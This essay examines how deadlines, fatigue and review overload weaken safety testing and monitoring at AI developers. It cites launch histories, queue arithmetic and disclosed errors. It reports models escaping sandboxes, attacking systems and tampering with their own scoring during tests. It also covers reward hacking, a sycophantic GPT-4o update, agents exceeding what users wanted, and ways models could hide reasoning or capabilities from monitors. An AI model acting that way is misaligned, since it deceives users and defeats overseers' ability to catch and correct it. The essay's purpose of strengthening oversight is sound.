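If a system shows no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore exclude failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Excluding rates above 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure, which at 300 runs a day takes ten days instead of one.

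A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has about a 74% chance of getting through the one-day test without misbehaving. If people then used it a million times a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

A developer with enough chips could do all 3,000 runs in an afternoon, but reading the transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Developers therefore leave most of this reading to automated graders. The calculation also assumes that the graders and reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 300 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above 2%. Tired reviewers could weaken a test without anyone noticing, because the number of runs would stay the same.

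The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and each task either always triggers the bad behaviour or never does. The repeats then add no information, and ten clean tasks rule out only a trigger rate above about 26% of tasks. A team would learn far more from writing new tasks than from rerunning the old ones, but writing good tasks takes time.

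Finding a capability is much quicker than ruling one out. Testers know a model can break into a well-defended system once it has done so, but if it fails 300 times, they still have to ask whether it would have succeeded with better tools. A short testing period can therefore be long enough to reveal that a model is very dangerous but much too short to rule out that it is moderately dangerous.

### The launch of GPT-4o

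OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is probably the best-documented case of shortened safety testing. OpenAI had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and the launch was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. *The Washington Post* found that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

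A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, gave a more favourable account, accepting that the timing had been "squeezed" but saying that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. OpenAI denied cutting corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

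The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without having to release the newest version. Rehearsals also save time that testers would otherwise spend fixing equipment. But neither measure gave anyone more time to investigate a puzzling result.

The most serious claims appear in the *Fortune* article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). The article's sources said OpenAI chose May 13 because Google would open its developer conference the next day. Safety teams had nine days and pleaded for more, but Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said the date couldn't change. One source said people had to work more than 20 hours a day to meet it. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported parts of this, and *Fortune* confirmed the timeline with several of its own sources.

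OpenAI had not fully finished or verified its tests when it launched GPT-4o, according to these sources, but its safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, or how effectively a model changes people's minds. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the new result suggested it was "high", and the company's policy was not to release models with a high rating.

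OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the medium rating was correct. It also denied that competitors influence its release dates and pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That record is weak evidence about the risk of persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report it as an accident.

Kahn and colleagues describe a rival's schedule, a short testing window, extreme hours and a disputed safety result in a single launch. Their account fits the proposed chain unusually well, but it doesn't show that tiredness caused a mistake. If the later result was right, the first team may have missed the problem because it was exhausted, because it had too few days, or because its test was poor. If OpenAI is right, the mistake was in the later test, which wasn't run under the launch deadline. Either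 way, two tests of the same model gave conflicting results on a rating that could have blocked its release, and OpenAI had to resolve the conflict after the public had the model.

OpenAI's next big launch caused similar arguments. Some staff thought that o1, a model designed for harder reasoning problems, was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release in September 2024. One source told *Fortune* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it quickly to impress investors in a funding round, and that staff were still refining its responses after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee said that the release had involved rigorous evaluations. The immediate pressure came from investors, but a company also impresses investors by being ahead of its rivals.

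### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety tests from months to days, as summarised in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the approach reckless. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and Windows Central reports that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

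That discovery is a good reason to worry about a one-week window, but later models should need less than six months of testing. GPT-4's testers presumably had to invent many of their methods, which testers in 2025 could reuse. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor also needs less investigation than a fundamentally new one. OpenAI therefore probably gave up less scrutiny than the fall from months to days suggests.

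Two narrower complaints are harder to answer. One is about testing checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training. If OpenAI sees no failures in 3,000 runs of a checkpoint and then trains the model further, the 0.1% limit on the failure rate no longer strictly applies to the final model. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be enough for tests of broad abilities, which seldom change much in the last days of training, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour.

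The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, a slow and expensive method in which testers train a model further on specialised material to see what a determined user could get out of it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

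Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had greatly shortened release cycles. According to Gizmodo, he added that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. The reorganisation was partly a response to this, and Chen wrote in a memo to staff that safety teams should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

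More frequent releases can tire testers even if each model gets as much testing as before. Suppose every release needs two weeks of intensive tests. A team that handles three releases a year spends six weeks on them, and one that handles twelve spends 24 weeks. The second team has much less time between launches to recover, repair faulty tests and build harder ones, so it may start each round of testing more tired and with worse tests.

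Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models, are also short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some said they now got days instead of weeks to test a model. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If such a connection allowed 300 runs a day and three groups shared it equally, each would need 30 days for 3,000 runs. Being better rested would not help evaluators finish sooner, although more time might relieve some of the stress already reported among government testers.

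Money also limits these groups. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that doing one hacking test responsibly would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, traced the short testing windows and limited access to the fact that outside testing is voluntary. Developers don't have to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them and can hardly insist on more time.

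Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, thinks the period just before release is the wrong time to reserve for safety testing, because a capable and badly behaved model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, since OpenAI's models carried it out during a safety test. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time without delaying a launch. But the model would keep changing as they worked, so they would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

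### What deadlines do to ordinary software

Software engineers worked under deadlines long before AI evaluators existed, and researchers have studied the effects in some detail. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured results, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality, though two of those three results were statistically negligible. The count of nine is less reliable than it appears because the review set no threshold for statistical significance and included at least one result with a p-value of 0.4.

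Seven papers found that time pressure improved efficiency, two found that it helped up to a point, and two found that it reduced it. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to medium pressure improves efficiency, and suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work.

In an experiment on manual software testing, also covered by the review, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects but found more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could together find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, or about as many defects for 59% less effort. A developer with a fixed launch date might therefore benefit from bringing in more testers for a short time. This would suit a broad search for bad behaviour better than elicitation, where a tester often has to build on what failed the day before.

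Under heavier pressure, programmers tend to skip the work that would reveal their mistakes. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, the most common answer. At one telecoms company, investigators blamed time pressure for 40% of all defects and for 70% of those in which the program used a wrong or inefficient method. A scorer that rewards the wrong behaviour is a defect of this kind. But investigators may blame deadlines too readily, since almost every project has one.

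The idea that moderate pressure is best has less support than its popularity suggests. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) compared teams' own estimates with the shorter schedules that managers imposed. Projects finished fastest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, for example from 100 days to 45. Deeper cuts made projects take longer. Schedule pressure had no significant effect on defects, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. The teams may also have asked for far more time than they needed.

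A later study using data from a much larger company, *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009), did not find the same curve. It found an optimum level of budget pressure but not of schedule pressure. The study adjusted for differences in quality, so its main results can't show whether rushed projects had more defects.

People may also cut corners because they fear the consequences of being late. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) uses a mathematical model of programmers who care about quality but expect a missed deadline to hurt their careers. In a real case that Austin cites, a team installing software in a new factory fell behind and took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, which in Reason's terms was a violation rather than an error. The team met its deadline. The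 software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have, according to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001).

Austin concludes that managers can sometimes prevent shortcuts by setting deadlines so tight that most people miss them. Being late then carries little stigma, so programmers can take the time to do the work properly. This works only if missing the date is acceptable. A tester may lose nothing by missing an internal target, but OpenAI could not treat May 13 as a date that everyone expected to miss, because Google's conference would open the next day whether or not GPT-4o was ready.

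### Faster tests and a delayed launch

OpenAI's main defence of shorter windows is that automation has made its tests more efficient. This is plausible, and it means window length is a poor measure of how much testing a model gets. But automation speeds up some stages far more than others. A ten-day window might consist of six days of runs followed by four days of human judgment. If automation makes the runs ten times as fast, the same work takes 4.6 days. If a manager hears that the tests are ten times as fast and allows two days, only 1.4 days remain for human judgment instead of four.

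Automation also gives testers new things to check. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to repair the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to hide its capabilities. Anthropic thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. The finding that the model was safe is also less reassuring because some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped to repair.

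A developer can also pause work when evidence is incomplete. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company had concluded this the night before, after only a few days of internal tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests.

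The first few days of tests had been enough to raise the alarm, and OpenAI spent several more weeks checking whether it was justified. It built the new test from recent flaws and had experts examine what Astra could do against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

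OpenAI also used the delay to improve Astra's safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but how much it proves about rare failures depends on the number of runs. Even 300 runs without an attempted attack would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

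OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the delay was very expensive and held up research for a long time. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They still work under time pressure, but if they run out of time, the activity is paused rather than allowed to continue.

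The two launches differ most in how OpenAI treated unfinished evidence. It accepted a preliminary judgment that GPT-4o was safe, but with Astra it treated a danger it couldn't rule out as a reason to wait. Waiting in such cases makes a short testing period much less dangerous, because a team that runs out of time delays the launch instead of approving it. It also gives managers a reason to schedule enough time for testing.

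Astra is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. Its framework also required stronger safeguards once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Still, competition did not force the company to keep to its schedule. OpenAI delayed Astra even though, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out, Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, in June.

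## What happens when people must review more than they can read

Reviewers can miss a serious fault because they have too much to check, even if they have slept well and no launch is near. This overload probably explains the extra errors on shorter shifts in the ROSTERS trial. More sleep does little to help a reviewer who has one minute for a file that takes ten minutes to read. AI developers increasingly face this problem, because AI models now write most of their code and staff spend more time checking it.

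### More code than anyone can read

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Engineers contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 30 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

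Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At forty-five times that rate, the engineer would contribute 4,500 lines a day, and a colleague who reads 500 lines an hour would need nine hours to read them. Even if each engineer checked only one other person's code, they would have no time for other work.

The figure of 45 probably exaggerates the load. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Some of it may be scripts for one-off experiments, which hardly anyone needs to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the typical engineer's increase at eight times in the second quarter of 2026, and acknowledged that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A few engineers running very large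 numbers of agents could pull the average far above the typical figure. But Anthropic also wrote there that human code review had become a bottleneck.

People who have an AI model write their code may also know it less well than if they had written it themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they don't understand why, and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

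Anthropic's staff can't check every action its AI agents take. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated check screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Reviewing each decision for just one second would have taken about 1,600 people working full-time.

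Other automated monitors search records of the agents' work afterwards. They pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Reviewers can read that many carefully, but only because the software has already filtered out the rest.

### Why backlogs appear suddenly

A review team can seem to be coping until shortly before it is overwhelmed. Suppose a team can rule on 100 flags a week on average, the flags arrive at random times, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a flag's arrival to the team's decision, in weeks, is

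1/(capacity − arrivals)

If 80 flags arrive each week, the average time is 1/20 of a week, or two hours of a 40-hour week. With 95 flags it is 1/5 of a week, or one working day. With 99 it is a full week, and with 100 or more the backlog grows without limit.

The delay rises so steeply because a team can't use a quiet day to rule on flags that haven't arrived yet. If it has plenty of spare capacity, it catches up soon after a busy day. If it has almost none, one bad week can leave it behind for months. An increase from 95 to 99 flags a week would eventually make the average delay five times as long, which a manager might not expect after seeing arrivals rise from 80 to 95 without much trouble.

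Fatigue can also cause long delays when a team is already near capacity. Suppose lost sleep slows reviewers by 4%, about as much as one short night slowed the search engine users in the Microsoft data. A team that could review 100 flags a week could then review only 96. This would hardly matter if it received 80 flags a week, but if it received 95, the average delay would rise from a day to a week. If the reviewers then stayed late to catch up, they would lose more sleep.

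Teams seldom let a backlog of flags grow forever. They may spend less time on each flag, make the monitor less sensitive, or close old flags without reading them. A team that works 40 hours and handles 100 flags can give each one 24 minutes. If it handles 200 in the same time, each gets 12. The backlog looks just as short, so a manager who watches only its size won't see that the reviews have become worse.

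### Rare faults and false alarms

Most of what a safety reviewer reads contains nothing wrong, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement, and it appears even in well-rested people.

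People are also more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

Automated monitors are meant to direct people to the few cases that matter, but people who get too many false alarms learn to ignore the monitors. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, although it has little to do with sleep. Researchers who recorded the alarms in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month counted about 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. Of the more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

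When an automated system is usually right, people tend to trust it too much. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on this and distinguished two overlapping problems. Complacency means checking the system too little, and it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means missing a problem because the system didn't report it, or following the system's advice when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

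An automated aid's mistakes can greatly reduce the accuracy of the people using it. In one flight simulation, students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while students whose aid failed to mention those events responded correctly to 59%. In a 2023 experiment, very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly about 82% of the time when an AI system suggested the right rating, and about 46% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

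Reading code differs from watching a dial or an X-ray because reviewers can set their own pace and go back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with a closer task, approving commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. The agent asked them for permission before running commands, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one of the requested commands with a clearly dangerous one.

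Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose and knew that someone was evaluating them in a test environment. Safety staff who understood the stakes would probably do better.

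Ordinary users approve 97% of such requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections are presumably because the user wants something different, not because they spotted a danger. Still, people seem to think harder when asked one important question than when asked many small ones.

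### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

Anthropic's backlog in the spring of 2026 built up even though the company had been developing tools to detect reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat went unnoticed until late in training. These tools had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But staff still had to rule on every flag, and flawed environments began to appear faster than Anthropic could remove or fix them.

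The company also found that some training runs had accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought to scoring. It traced this to wrong software settings and found further problems in code that had become messy over time.

During April's month-long freeze on changes, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. They flagged problems in over 10% of the environments then in use, including loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could return to training.

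The queue model helps explain why a freeze can work better than longer hours. Suppose a team has 400 flags waiting, can handle 100 a week, and receives 95 new ones each week. The backlog shrinks by five a week, so clearing it takes 80 weeks. If overtime raises the team's capacity by 10%, clearing it still takes about 27 weeks. If new flags stop arriving, the team can clear it in four weeks without overtime.

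Some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about them as false positives. Anthropic says the pace of production strained its system, but it doesn't explain these dismissals or mention tiredness. Alarm fatigue is one possible explanation. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 180 sound ones. Two thirds of its flags are false. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right twice as often as wrong, but would let 90 flawed environments through. Dismissing a flag also saves someone the work of repairing an environment.

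Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This is sensible, but it could bring the backlog back. If each decision takes 10% longer, a team that could handle 100 flags a week can handle only about 91, and it will fall behind if 95 new ones arrive each week. The team would need more reviewers, fewer new environments, or a monitor with fewer false alarms. Anthropic expects that working more closely with environment owners will make its monitors more precise.

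To find out how much damage flawed environments can do, the company trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Training only on flawed environments is much more extreme than a few mistaken dismissals, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm those dismissals did, but it does make them more worrying than ordinary software bugs.

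After the security incidents of July 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some still needed human review. During such a pause, as with OpenAI's delay of Astra, a slow review holds up work instead of letting a flaw through, but it also gives managers a reason to hurry the reviewers.

### Busier days with AI tools

AI tools could give people more time for careful review if employers kept the amount of work the same, but Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, did not see this happen at an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed the company for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews in joint work with Aruna Ranganathan, then described the results to Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

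Employees took on tasks that other people would once have done. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running while they reviewed code or attended meetings. They often did this without being asked. They found the work exciting at the time, but some later described feeling stretched and less able to switch off. Ye warns that the extra effort can become expected, which pushes people to take on still more, and that constant switching between tasks with little recovery can impair judgment and increase errors. The claim about judgment and errors is a plausible inference from observation and interviews at one company, not a measured result.

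Staff at leading AI developers also told the BBC that AI tools had not reduced the amount of work their employers expected, according to TechSpot. In many cases, they said, employers asked for more, though some staff already worked very long weeks. Amin Shali, a former Google employee, said that internal engineering systems failed more often after Google moved computing resources to AI projects, and that engineers often had to work through the night to deal with the problems.

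Supervising AI may be tiring in itself. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 American workers for the Boston Consulting Group. Those whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. People felt most productive using three AI tools at once and less productive using more than four.

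Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity. ITPro reports that the figure was 18% in software engineering. Workers with this fatigue reported 39% more major errors than others did.

This last number is weak evidence. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the question was about fatigue that "results from" excessive use of AI, so respondents had to judge what caused their fatigue as well as whether they had it. The answers are also self-reported, like the doctors' errors, and people who make serious mistakes may feel more exhausted afterwards. The survey supports separating fatigue from burnout, since workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores.

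### Can automated review catch what people miss?

Automated reviewers don't get bored or need sleep, so developers could use more of them to address much of the worry about overloaded staff. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, its automated check blocked 89%, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check's performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the check the default, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come only from a test that favored the check.

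The software check caught 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the check allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also unusually hard for people to catch.

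Automated review catches some faults that skilled engineers miss. Anthropic estimated that its current automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a real improvement, because these bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, but about two thirds would still have got through.

The check on coding agents did somewhat worse with real cases than with the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

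Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more false alarms. A fast first stage missed about 7% of the dangerous actions but also stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Developers face this trade-off whenever they filter alarms to reduce their reviewers' workload. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

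Haste can also weaken automated review. In July 2026, Anthropic wanted to quickly disclose any cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Partly because of the volume, it had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR.

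Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected. A person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed more than 380 years of full-time work. No human team could realistically do this, so without automated review, transcripts at that scale would go unreviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

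A bad explanation can also mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's chain of thought. The monitor missed the worst of the incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour, so developers can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of monitor.

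Developers can find problems that all their monitors miss by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that passed every monitor. This works well for common problems, but finding rare ones is slow. If one in 1,000 of these transcripts contains a serious problem, a team that reads 50 a week will need about 14 weeks to have an even chance of reading one that does, and the team must still recognise the problem.

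## Documented errors in safety-relevant work at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described several mistakes in their safety-relevant work, and neither names fatigue as a cause. Their explanations mostly involve wrong settings, missing checks, and information that didn't reach the people who needed it. This is only weak evidence that the staff involved were well rested, because neither company has published how long they had slept or worked.

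### Chains of thought exposed to scoring

In the spring of 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally let automatic scorers read models' chains of thought during training. A model penalized for writing about cheating may cheat without mentioning it, so staff who monitor its reasoning lose a way to catch the cheating.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to tasks involving graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the exposure had changed Mythos Preview, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. The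 company acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, pointed out that this had happened before. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate technical error that exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning (under 0.01%) to scoring near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid this. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error.

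Redwood's guess at the cause, which it called wild speculation, was that many groups were probably building training environments in parallel, any of them could have made the mistake, and nobody was responsible for making sure none had. It estimated that someone should have been able to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks' work.

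The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of attempts are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find, since a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected attempt. Redwood made its estimates with hindsight, while a checker would have had many other possible faults to look for. But Anthropic already knew from the smaller error that this fault could occur.

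If Redwood's guess is right, more sleep would have helped little, because nobody had been assigned the job. Haste could still have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry might have spent the two weeks. Redwood cautioned against judging all of Anthropic's safety work by these errors. Anthropic's case that its models were safe did not depend much on their chains of thought, and the company probably took more care with the evidence that mattered most to that case.

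In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. In May, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Its staff had built a system to detect graders (AI models that score other models' work) with access to chains of thought, and had run it on past training runs. An affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Letting a grader see the reasoning did not measurably change its scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found this measure unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

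Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only then, the penalty would apply in 15 of every million attempts (1.5% × 0.1%). That is too few to show up in average scores, but in a very large training run it might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood's figure for this example is ten times too high, apparently because of a multiplication error. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had taught the models to suppress such statements at perhaps 3%.

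### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

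OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

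The trial with users probably had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would presumably do well in them. This would fit the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which an error gets through when successive safeguards share a weakness.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline or tired staff. Running the same tests for longer would probably have given the same reassuring result, though with more time the expert testers might have turned their vague unease into a specific complaint. By its own account, OpenAI misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepting it. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

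### Two leaks in one week

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported on March 26 that outsiders could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the content management system (CMS) behind the company's website, including a draft announcement of the model, Mythos. The CMS made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them private. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It secured the files after *Fortune* told it about them, but does not seem to have said how long they had been publicly accessible.

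When files are public by default, some leaks are almost inevitable. Someone who remembers to restrict access 99 times out of 100 will still expose about 30 files in 3,000. If files were private by default, the same forgetfulness would at worst leave a picture missing from a web page.

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of the code. An outsider quickly noticed, and within hours people had copied the code widely. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

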